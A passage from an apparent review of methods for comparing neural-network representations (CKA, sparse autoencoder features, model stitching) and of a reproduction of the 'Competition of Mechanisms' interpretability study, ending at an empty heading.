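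Averaging over the tokens of the prompt did not help. The average scored only 0.184, about the same as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt, probably because the representations of early tokens reflect little of the prompt.

The choice of token can even reverse a conclusion. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues measured how many of a caption's ten nearest neighbours matched those of its image. With averages, the generated text did better than the caption, at 0.121 against 0.078. With last tokens it did worse, at 0.029 against 0.062. A likely reason is that the 128-token limit often stops the text in the middle of a sentence, so its last token is arbitrary. (By definition, 0.121 should equal the 0.154 in the table above. The two analyses probably processed the activations differently.)

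An average is also less noisy than a single token, and the researchers checked whether that could explain the gain. They added random noise to the averaged vectors 100 times. Debiased CKA was higher without the noise when the images were correct, but not when they were shuffled, so averaging does not raise the score between unrelated representations. Standard CKA was misleading because adding noise raised it. Noise spreads the variance over more dimensions, which increases the participation ratio and therefore the small-sample bias.

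Wang and colleagues conclude that different tokens carry complementary information. The noise test cannot establish this, because averaging would also help with the correct images and not with shuffled ones if every token carried the same signal plus its own noise. Their stronger evidence comes from images with separate captions for different regions. Combining the texts generated from three regions, which clearly contain different information, gave a higher score than any one text alone.

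Two language models are also hard to compare on generated text. They process different inputs if each generates its own text, but if they share a text, at least one is processing something it did not generate, which can affect the comparison. Qwen3-14B's score first rose and then fell as the researchers averaged over more of a text generated by OLMo3-7B. In one example, OLMo3-7B had incorrectly placed a Dublin power station in Ontario.

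The best layer also depends on which tokens are compared. Late layers scored highest for generated tokens and middle layers for prompt tokens.

### When tokenisers split text differently

Averaging gives one vector per prompt regardless of the tokeniser, but the number of tokens still affects the result. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* explains this with a simple model in which each token's vector is the sum of a direction common to all tokens and independent noise. Averaging preserves the common direction and shrinks the noise. For two unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine similarity is about

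$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},$$

where ρ is the squared length of the noise divided by that of the common direction. If ρ is 10, two unrelated texts of 10 tokens each score 0.50, and two of 100 tokens each score 0.91.

The effect is large in practice. The paper compared solutions to the same 164 programming problems in four languages, using four code models. The ratio of token counts alone explained 52% to 75% of the variance in how close the other languages seemed to Python, which needs the fewest tokens. CKA removes the common direction when it centres the columns, but short texts keep more of their noise, so they lie further from the average and count for more in the score.

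Models with different tokenisers can be compared on words that are a single token in every model. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* found that 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words met this condition for five tokenisers, and compared language models on 1,456 of them. The rows of the representation matrices then correspond exactly, but the result covers only common words, not whole prompts.

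*Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* instead compared the tokens that an English sentence shares with its translation, using at least three per pair. For English and French in Mistral-7B, the average CKA was 0.9997. The paper's conclusion that this shows genuine convergence between the languages is doubtful, because with three tokens and 4,096 units, standard CKA is about 0.999 even for unrelated random numbers. The shared tokens also probably include many full stops and commas, and some of Mistral-7B's largest activations occur at punctuation.

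### A few very large activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations can be thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. The large values occurred in only two units, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared in layer 2 and stayed nearly constant until layer 30. In LLaMA2-13B they occurred only at the first token, while in Mistral-7B they also occurred at other punctuation and at some words with little meaning, such as "and".

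These values barely depend on the text, but setting four of them to zero destroyed LLaMA2-7B's ability to predict text. Setting them to their averages instead changed almost nothing. An earlier paper, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), had shown how such values affect similarity scores. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the cosine similarity between two first tokens averaged above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens in other positions.

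Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how strongly one such token dominates a text's representation when each row is a token. If the first token's vector has squared length M and the other tokens' squared lengths add up to R, a single direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. For a text of 100 tokens in which the first token's vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, that is 99.99%. When the researchers stopped Llama-3-8B from producing the large first-token activations, this dominance largely disappeared.

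CKA centres each unit, so a large value that is the same for every prompt should have no effect. But if prompts differ in length, averaging over tokens makes that value differ between prompts. Suppose two models each have a unit with an activation of 2,600 at the first token and close to zero at all other tokens. For four prompts of 10, 10, 20 and 20 tokens, the unit's averages are about 260, 260, 130 and 130. Centring turns these into 65, 65, −65 and −65, so the unit now encodes the length of the prompt.

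Give each model one more unit, which represents content. In model A it holds (1, −1, 1, −1) and in model B it holds (1, −1, −1, 1), so the two models disagree completely about content. All inner products between the large units and the content units are zero. The feature form then gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{16{,}900^2}{16{,}900^2+4^2}\approx 0.99999994.$$

Without the large unit, CKA is 0. A real layer has thousands of ordinary units, but they may not reduce the large unit's influence much. If 4,000 of them each had a standard deviation of 0.2, the large unit would still account for 96% of the variance.

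The same unit can also make CKA low when two models agree. Suppose model B has no large unit and represents content exactly as model A does. CKA is then 4²/(16,900 × 4), or about 0.0002. The dominant images in the ResNets had a similar effect on CKA, but those were unusual inputs, and the large unit has this effect even with ordinary prompts.

Taking the last token does not always avoid the problem. LLaMA2-7B can have very large activations at the first full stop, which is also the last token in a one-sentence prompt. If some prompts end in a full stop and others in a question mark, the score may mainly reflect the difference in punctuation. Even if every prompt ends the same way, centring doesn't remove all of the effect. Sun and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B's largest activation had a standard deviation of 141 across texts, which is small relative to its average of 2,557 but very large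 relative to the other units.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. Averaging over all tokens, including the first, gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for essentially any two words. Even with the first token left out, CKA between the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5 was only 0.013 to 0.015, while untrained versions of the two models scored 0.81 to 0.82. Mutual nearest neighbours gave the opposite order, with 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit blames a few very large units in the trained models. That fits the CKA result, but the study used only 24 pairs of words, so small-sample bias alone could explain the untrained models' high score.

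The effect varies with the model and the tokens used. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports maximum activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. However, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found very large activations at the first token in Llama-3-8B, so the two studies probably recorded different tokens. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which pooled tokens from 100 prompts, the largest unit accounted for about 9% of the variance on average and at most 17%.

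Researchers can leave out the first token, set the largest units to zero or cap extreme values, and the choice can change the score considerably. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* reports an average debiased CKA of 0.76 between language models from different families, and 0.88 after capping values at the 95th percentile. Neither score is the correct one, because the first gives more weight to large activations that the models may use, while the second shows more of what the remaining units have in common. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) states which unit was set to zero in each Gemma model before computing cosine similarities between languages. Readers need this detail to repeat the analysis.

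### Three ways of reporting layers

A study can report similarity scores for one layer chosen in advance, for every pair of layers, or only for the pair with the highest score.

| Scores in the full table | Second layer of both models | Best pair | Average of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on the diagonal, 0.3 elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.8 everywhere | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 between the first layer of one and the last of the other, 0.3 elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

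The best layer pair has a similarity score of 0.8 in all three cases. This score shows that some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other, but not that the two models go through similar stages in the same order. It also needs to be corrected for the search over layer pairs.

Choosing a layer in advance avoids a search over layers and supports a claim about that depth. But if the score is low, the reader can't tell whether the models differ or the researcher paired the wrong layers. Using several depths reduces this risk. For example, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) averages its scores over layers at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's depth. But an average can hide changes between layers. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, the gaps between groups of sentences that shared different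 properties, such as meaning or grammatical form, narrowed towards the later layers.

Only the full table of scores for all layer pairs can support the claim that two models share a sequence of representations, because it also shows the scores of layers that should not match. An average hides those scores. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* includes the average over all layer pairs among its summary scores. With this average, a model compared with itself would score below 1 whenever its layers differ, and a model whose layers are all similar would score higher against itself than a model whose layers are different.

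## Whether similar representations show that two networks compute the same way

A similarity score can be free of small-sample bias and stable across prompts without showing what two networks have in common. Researchers often want to use the score as evidence that the networks work the same way.

1. The representations of two networks get a high similarity score on some probe set.
2. So the networks encode the same information about these inputs.
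3. So they use this information in the same way, meaning that the same internal steps lead from input to output.

Neither "so" follows automatically. Researchers have tested both on networks whose tasks, weights or architecture they knew.

### High scores without the same information

Two networks that rely on different cues can still have similar representations if those cues occur together in the probe set. Suppose every photograph of a fish shows water and every photograph of a bird shows sky. One network recognises animals by their shape, and another responds only to the background. Both give similar activations to two fish and different ones to a fish and a bird, so their tables of distances between images match. Adding photographs of birds over water would reveal the difference.

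*Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic* shows that RSA scores can easily be high for two systems that classify objects differently. Neuroscientists often treat a high RSA score as evidence that an image network is a good model of biological vision, although these networks fail to account for most psychological experiments on vision. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, a longer treatment by Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, describes contradictory findings from RSA comparisons of image networks and primates.

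A high score can also come from activity unrelated to the task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) simulated two systems that shared more and more task-irrelevant activity. RSA scores quickly levelled off as this activity dominated the task-relevant part, while a measure restricted to the task-relevant part hardly changed. Real networks may have a similar problem. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many small networks trained on known pairs of tasks. Ideally, networks trained on the same two tasks would score highest, followed by those with one task in common. The paper concludes that RSA can mislead in such comparisons because some features account for much more of the variance than others.

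### The same information, used differently

Two networks can have identical hidden representations and still compute different outputs from them. For example, suppose both networks have a hidden layer of two units, and on the same four inputs the first unit's activations are (1, 1, −1, −1) and the second's are (1, −1, 1, −1). CKA between the hidden layers is 1. If one network outputs the sum of its units, (2, 0, 0, −2), and the other outputs the difference, (0, 2, −2, 0), the correlation between the outputs is zero.

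Researchers usually compare many layers, and a later layer can show a difference that an earlier one does not. This is a good reason to look at the full table of layers. But two networks can also reach similar representations at every recorded layer by different steps in between.

### The same function with different representations

Researchers also take a low score as evidence that two networks compute differently. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works out when this inference is justified for linear networks with two layers of weights. In these networks, any invertible linear map can be applied to the hidden layer without changing the network's function, as long as the second layer applies the inverse. Networks that compute the same function can therefore have many different tables of inner products. The first layer can also carry information that the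 task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels it.

Together, these freedoms allow almost any hidden representation. Braun and colleagues found weights that arranged the hidden representations of the inputs in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. When they let networks drift at random through the weights that solve a task perfectly, RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably. How well linear regression could predict one network's hidden layer from another's depended mainly on how constrained the two solutions were, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

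The same freedom exists in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations on 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. Other changes, such as adding a hidden unit with no outgoing weights, preserve the output exactly for all inputs. If the added unit's activations vary enough, CKA with the original network can fall close to zero.

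Ordinary training is unlikely to produce elephants, and Braun and colleagues also identified what rules them out. Generalising well to new data does not, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With a single hidden unit, an input of 1 and a target output of 1, the weights must satisfy w₁w₂ = 1. Adding independent noise of variance σ² to both gives an expected squared error of

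$$\sigma^2(w_1^2+w_2^2)+\sigma^4.$$

For w₁ = w₂ = 1, the first term is 2σ². For w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it is about 100σ², although the two networks are equivalent without noise. In the general linear case, the solutions that tolerate weight noise best all have the same table of inner products, which the training data fully determine. Training often favours small weights, so this is a plausible reason why real networks trained on the same task tend to have similar representations. It also means that the similarity comes from both the task and a preference for certain solutions, which a network trained differently may not share.

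### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

One might expect the freedom to disappear in the last layer before the output, since the output depends on it so directly. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, tested this for models that compute the probability of a label y for an input x as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

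Here f(x) is the representation of the input and g(y) is a vector for each label. Language models have this form, with the next token as the label. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's. (CKA can still be below 1, since it is not invariant to all such maps.)

Nielsen and colleagues proved that this guarantee fails when the probabilities are only nearly the same, provided the number of labels is at least M + 1, where M is the number of dimensions of the representation. There are then pairs of models whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is arbitrarily small, while their representations remain far from linearly related. Language models easily meet this condition because they have far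 more tokens than dimensions.

The construction places the inputs for each label in a cluster around that label's vector, then rearranges the clusters in the second model. Both models still give each input the same most likely label, but they rank the other labels differently. Making the label vectors longer pushes the probabilities of those other labels towards zero, so the different rankings hardly affect the KL divergence between the models. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations never exceeded 0.001.

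Nielsen and colleagues found a similar result in ordinary training, using image networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a final representation of only two dimensions. In one network the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another it lay between cars and horses. The two networks had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55.

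This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were not nearly the same. The test loss is the KL divergence from the correct labels to the model's predictions, so the networks differed from each other about as much as each differed from the labels. The experiment does show that equally good models can have dissimilar representations. With ten classes in two dimensions, the clusters also have to sit next to one another in some order, which would matter less in a wider layer.

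Nielsen and colleagues also found a distance between output distributions that does limit how dissimilar the representations can be. It compares log probabilities, so differences in the probabilities of unlikely labels also affect it. In experiments with artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers were closer to each other under this distance and had more similar representations.

### Identifying a known network among six candidates

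The theory shows that networks with similar representations can compute differently, but not how often they do. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) tested the inference from similar representations to similar computation on realistic networks. Neuroscientists compare candidate networks with brain recordings and often infer from the best match how the brain is built. Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network with a known architecture and checked whether the best match had the same architecture.

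The six candidates were three convolutional networks (AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18), a recurrent network (CORnet-S), a vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The target had the same architecture as one of the candidates but a different seed, except for MLP-Mixer, where the target and candidate had identical weights. The researchers used 3,200 images of synthetic objects and recorded 3,000 units from each target layer, because brain recordings also cover only some of the cells.

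Linear CKA gave the correct architecture the highest score for every target network, although some wrong candidates came close. Recording all the units made the margin larger. Linear regression identified the correct architecture for most layers but not for several in VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. For some layers of ResNet18, the best match was CORnet-S, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that ResNet18 has recurrent connections.

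CKA succeeded, but the test was easy in one respect because the list of candidates always contained the right answer. Neuroscientists have no such list, and they usually want to identify a general design principle rather than an exact architecture. Han and colleagues therefore compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 vision transformers with three new targets that were not among the candidates. The table gives the number of target layers at which the two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

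| Target | CKA | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| VGG13 (convolutional) | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 (convolutional) | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 7 | 1 |

Each group had so few networks that a real difference between the groups could fail to reach significance. But even where their averages differed, individual scores overlapped at almost all layers, so a researcher who tested only one network of each kind could easily pick the wrong design.

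How clearly the correct architecture stood out also depended on the images. Han and colleagues measured this by taking the difference between the correct architecture's score and the average of the others, then dividing it by their sum. Photographs and synthetic objects gave higher values than images of texture and noise. However, there were only 135 texture and noise images, compared with at least 3,000 of each other kind. For representations with a participation ratio of 25, chance alone gives a standard CKA of about 0.16 with 135 images and less than 0.01 with 3,000. The higher chance level raises all the scores and makes the correct one stand out less, so the number of images may explain part of the result.

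Another comparison suggests that regression scores have little room left to improve as a test of architecture. AlexNet predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet, and sometimes slightly better, even though only the second AlexNet shares its architecture.

### Universal features in language models

For language models, researchers have tried to get closer to the mechanism by comparing features instead of whole layers. Many of them use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because a single unit often seems to respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a small network that turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from that list:

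$$\hat x=W'\,\sigma(Wx+b).$$

Each entry in the list is a feature, and the matching column of W′ is its direction in the activation space. A feature might respond to percent signs or to adverbs of frequency.

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested their hypothesis that different language models arrange their features in similar ways, even if the features themselves aren't identical.

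1. Run both models on the same text, and pair each feature of one with the feature of the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
2. Drop pairs that respond mainly to spaces or punctuation, pairs with no common keyword among their five strongest tokens, and features that appear in several pairs.
3. Compare the directions of the remaining features using SVCCA and RSA. The rows of the two matrices are now features instead of inputs.

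For the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when features were paired at random. RSA was only 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. Groups of features about one subject also matched well. In two small Pythia models, for example, 24 emotion-related features had an SVCCA of 0.83, compared with 0.15 for random pairs.

The random pairs show that the matching is informative, but not that the models' feature spaces are similar overall. Only 10% to 30% of the pairs usually remained after the filters, which had selected them for responding to the same words. A better control is to run the whole procedure on a model without learned structure, as Lan and colleagues did with a version of Pythia-70m that had random weights in every layer after the embedding. The scores were very low and only about 1% of pairs remained, so the method doesn't produce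 high scores regardless of the model.

Another of Lan and colleagues' controls is harder to reconcile with the claim. They trained two SAEs with different seeds on the same layers of Pythia-70m, and the average similarity between matching layers was 0.376, lower than for SAEs from two different Gemma models. They attribute this to short training, since their SAEs were trained on about 1% as much text as the best public ones for Pythia-70m. That is plausible, but it means the score depends on the SAEs as well as the language models.

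In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with different seeds on the same activations in the same order. They then matched features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by input weights in W and matching by direction in W′ gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

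| Model and SAE | Result |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 features, two seeds | 42% of features shared |
| Pythia-160M, 32,768 features, nine seeds | about 35% found in only one SAE |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 features, two seeds | 30% of features shared |

The threshold of 0.7 isn't especially strict, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two directions. Matching each feature with its nearest neighbour, without requiring one-to-one pairs, gave almost the same share. Many features that appeared in only one SAE had clear interpretations, so they weren't all noise.

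Agreement between SAEs fell as the number of features grew and rose with longer training. SAEs of an older type, which use a penalty to keep most features at zero, agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies that used smaller SAEs of the older type had found more than 90% of features shared in GPT-2, so the 30% for Llama 3 is not a general figure for language models.

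Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features a model really uses. Their results are compatible with the modest universality claim that some features recur across seeds and models. But if a feature appears in one model's SAE and not in another's, the difference may come from the SAEs' random seeds rather than from the models. Even a feature that recurs everywhere may play no part in a given behaviour. Only interventions, such as those in circuit studies, can test whether it does.

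Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Lan and colleagues used that collection for Gemma 2, so the shared seed could have raised their scores for Gemma-2-9B and its Instruct version, whose SAEs have the same shape. Its effect on models of different widths is less clear.

### Testing whether one network can use another's activations

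Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations, rather than comparing their geometry. A researcher takes the first layers of one network and the last layers of another, freezes both, and trains a simple layer to connect them. The connecting layer usually applies only a linear map and a shift, so that it can translate between the two networks without solving the task itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) measures the stitching penalty, which is the increase in error relative to the network that supplied the last layers. It argues that stitching tells researchers more than similarity scores do.

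Stitching tests whether the later layers can work with the representation they receive, which CKA does not test. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that the similarity of two representations' kernels can be used to bound the error after stitching. High similarity can therefore support a claim that one representation can replace another.

Successful stitching may not show that two networks have similar representations. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that small ResNets could be stitched with high accuracy even when the layer supplying the activations came much later in its network than the layer receiving them. They suggest that the connecting layer learns to produce some input that leads to the right answer, instead of the representation that the receiving layer normally gets. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional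 Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clustered random noise into trained image networks.

Noise can work if it forms tight clusters, one for each class. Suppose there are ten clusters in a space of at least nine dimensions. Unless their centres happen to lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions, a linear map with a shift can send them to any ten points. The connecting layer can therefore send each cluster to a point that the later layers classify correctly, so success shows only that the classes were already separate.

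Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, designed a stricter version for image networks.

1. Start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's activations at the chosen layer are almost the same as for a real training image.
2. Train the connecting layer on these artificial images, using the second network's own outputs for them as the target.
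3. Test the stitched network on real images.

The second network's outputs are useful targets if it also treats the artificial and the real image alike. Otherwise, the connecting layer learns the wrong answers and the stitched network fails.

In one test, the first network was trained on CIFAR-10 images with added pixels whose colour indicated the class. It did only slightly better than chance on ordinary images, so it evidently relied on the added pixels. Ordinary stitching into a normal CIFAR-10 network at the deeper layers still produced predictions that agreed closely with the normal network's. Under the stricter version of stitching, agreement quickly fell to chance, but it fell less for a network that differed from the normal one only in its random seed.

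Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no independent standard exists for measuring how similar two networks' functions are, and they tested only image classifiers. Their method may also be too strict for some purposes, because networks that respond differently to noise-like images could still process ordinary images the same way.

### When hard tasks force networks to align

The best theoretical case for the inference starts from the idea that if a task is so hard that few networks of a given size can solve it, two that do are likely to resemble each other. *Contravariance Theory* turns this idea into theorems by distinguishing weak alignment, where a linear map with a shift turns one layer's activations into the other's, from strong alignment, where individual units match apart from their order and scale.

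One theorem applies when two networks are weakly aligned at two neighbouring layers. A nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, so two networks whose units point in different directions would usually come apart after it. If they are still weakly aligned at the next layer, the units that matter must match. When the first network solves the task with a loss of at most ε,

$$\text{share of matched units}\;\ge\;\frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d},$$

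where d is the number of units in that network's layer and m(ε) is the smallest number of them that any solution has to use. If a task requires 600 of 1,000 units, at least 60% of the units match. An easy task may require only 20, and then the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

According to a second theorem, if two networks have no redundant units and are weakly aligned at a late layer, their earlier layers are strongly aligned too, apart from rare exceptions. This would go much of the way towards justifying inferring shared computation from similar representations, since the networks would have matching units at each layer.

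Whether real networks meet these conditions is uncertain. Large networks often contain redundancy. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, could delete layers from some ResNets with little effect on accuracy. The alignment at the late layer also has to be very close, because the bound lets errors grow as they are carried back to earlier layers. The bound uses the squared error, which can grow about a million times if the error can double at each of ten layers. Nielsen and colleagues' result also means that nearly equal output probabilities do not guarantee alignment at the late layer.

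Under *Contravariance Theory*, near-perfect linear CKA is enough for weak alignment because it implies a close fit after rotation and rescaling. For transformers, the unit-level results cover the attention and feedforward parts inside each block, but not the individual units of the residual stream, the running sum that passes from block to block. The theory predicts only weak alignment in the residual stream, where most of the language-model studies above recorded their activations.

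## Rerunning claimed language-model mechanisms from released code

A similarity score does not show how a network produces its answers. Researchers test claims about this mechanism by changing an activation inside the network and measuring how the output changes. Several well-known claims of this kind concern language models that anyone can download, and the original studies released their code, so other researchers have been able to rerun the experiments.

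### How researchers test a mechanism

These claims usually concern attention heads and feedforward blocks. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, using weights that set how much each earlier token contributes. A feedforward block processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

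In an ablation, a researcher overwrites a component's activation so that it no longer carries the information under study. If the component helps produce the right answer, that answer's logit should fall. Setting the activation to zero can give later layers input unlike anything in training, because the component may never output zero in normal use. Replacing the activation with its average over similar prompts is milder, because it removes only what varies between those prompts.

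Activation replacement, or patching, swaps a component's activation for its activation on a different prompt. For example, a researcher stores one head's output on "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", inserts it into a run on "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and checks whether "Mary" becomes less likely. The researcher can also insert the head's output on the second prompt into a run on the first and check whether "Mary" becomes more likely.

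To test a whole circuit C, researchers ablate everything outside it:

$$F(x)=M\big(x\mid do(a=\tilde a)\ \text{for every } a\notin C\big).$$

M is the full model, a is an activation and ã is its replacement. If F gives nearly the same outputs as M, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour on those prompts.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) break such a test down into six choices, including the replacement value, the tokens affected and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six choices the same way.

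### A stored fact against a false statement

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, studied what language models do when a prompt contradicts a stored fact. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the stored fact, "Apple", or copy "Google" from the first sentence. The researchers ran their main experiments on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and repeated them on the much larger Pythia-6.9B. GPT-2 small copied the false answer for 96% of 10,000 prompts.

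To find the components responsible, the researchers multiplied each component's output by the matrix that the model uses to compute its final logits. This method, the logit lens, estimates how much a component adds to the logit of each possible answer. They then computed

$$\Delta=\text{logit added to the false answer}-\text{logit added to the true answer},$$

which is positive for a component that favours copying.

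Attention blocks had larger values than feedforward blocks in almost every layer. Several heads in the later layers favoured copying, among them L9H6 and L9H9 (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, counting from zero). Two others, L10H7 and L11H10, together accounted for about 70% of the negative contributions. They also attended to "Google", but lowered its logit rather than raising the logit of "Apple". When the model predicts the fact, it therefore seems to do so mainly because these two heads suppress copying.

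Ablating the two heads and strengthening them both supported this. Ablation lowered the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, while multiplying the heads' attention to the false answer by five raised the share from 4% to 50%. In Pythia, the same multiplication applied to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Ortu and colleagues had tried four multipliers and kept the one that gave the most factual answers, but a rise from 4% to 50% is far too large for that choice to explain.

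### What the reproduction recovered

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) reran the study on both models. The original code was public, but it was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they ran. The team fixed coding errors that had led to mismatched results, rewrote the plotting scripts and released everything as a single codebase. The final experiments, including the new ones, took 57 hours on one graphics card, and tests and failed runs took another 40.5 hours.

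Ortu and colleagues wrote that they kept only prompts whose fact the model completes correctly when there is no false statement. However, 9,137 of the 10,000 published prompts for Pythia met this criterion, and only 5,179 of the 10,000 for GPT-2 small did. For the other prompts, the model may have had no stored fact to compete with the false statement.

Dotsinski and colleagues therefore pooled the prompts and filtered them again for each model, which left 6,098 for GPT-2 small. They also required the model to give one of the two expected answers. On these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the factual answer 5% of the time. Strengthening the two heads raised this to 46%, close to the original 50%. They also confirmed that attention blocks contribute more than feedforward blocks and that a few specialised heads dominate. The central result therefore held in a reproduction that, because the prompts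 changed, was also a robustness check.

One claim did not hold up. Ortu and colleagues wrote that early layers encode the fact at the position of the subject, such as "iPhone", but neither the new results nor the original ones showed this in Pythia.

In one passage, the reproduction wrongly describes L10H7 and L11H10 as the main sources of the false answer, whereas the original study found that they suppress it. It also calls the intervention an ablation, although the intervention strengthens the heads' attention. Readers who know only the reproduction could easily conclude that these heads promote the false answer.

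### A newer model, other wording and other subjects

Dotsinski and colleagues next tried Llama 3.1 8B. They found one head that clearly favoured copying, while support for the factual answer was spread over many heads. Switching off the copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, had little effect, and the share of factual answers rose only from 15% to 22%. Either this model spreads the computation over more heads, or the logit lens missed the heads that matter. Ablating each of the model's 1,024 heads in turn would help decide between these explanations, because this does not rely on the logit lens.

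Prompt wording also changed the results. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words and, in a separate test, replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". The table gives GPT-2 small's factual answers as a share of its factual and copied answers combined.

| Prompt | Unchanged model | Both heads strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| "Redefine" | 5% | 46% |
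| "Review" | 2% | 31% |
| "Fact Check" | 3% | 32% |
| "Validate" | 6% | 50% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 50% | 94% |

Phrasing the prompt as a question had about the same effect as strengthening the heads, probably because the original prompt repeats a sentence almost word for word, which makes the model more likely to finish it in the same way. But for the question format, the researchers kept only facts that the model also recalled when asked a question, so the model may have learned these facts better.

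The 94% figure also needs correcting. With the heads strengthened, 1,403 of the 4,329 question prompts got an answer that was neither factual nor copied, so 64% of all answers were factual. Copied answers fell by 1,996, while factual ones rose by 593. This supports the original explanation, because heads that only suppress copying would often leave the model with some other answer.

The prompts' topics mattered most for the interpretation. Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the original GPT-2 prompts into 26 categories, and more than half fell into two, vehicles and computers. Nearly all of these prompts concern which company makes a product, and the product's name often begins with the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". The logit for "Honda" may then be high at the subject position because the word is there. Once the heads suppress the false answer, the model could also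 copy "Honda" from the prompt without recalling any fact.

After the researchers strengthened the two heads, factual answers outnumbered copied ones only for vehicles, computers and the related category of internet and telecommunications. An overall figure of 50% can hide such a split. For example, if the intervention produced 80% factual answers for products and 20% for everything else, the overall figure would be 50% if the two groups were the same size. On prompts from another dataset, MQuAKE, most categories changed little, but only 228 of those prompts passed the filters.

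The two heads therefore affect copying in GPT-2 small, and the intervention is reproducible. The broader claim that they determine whether the model uses stored knowledge or the prompt has much weaker support outside product names.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

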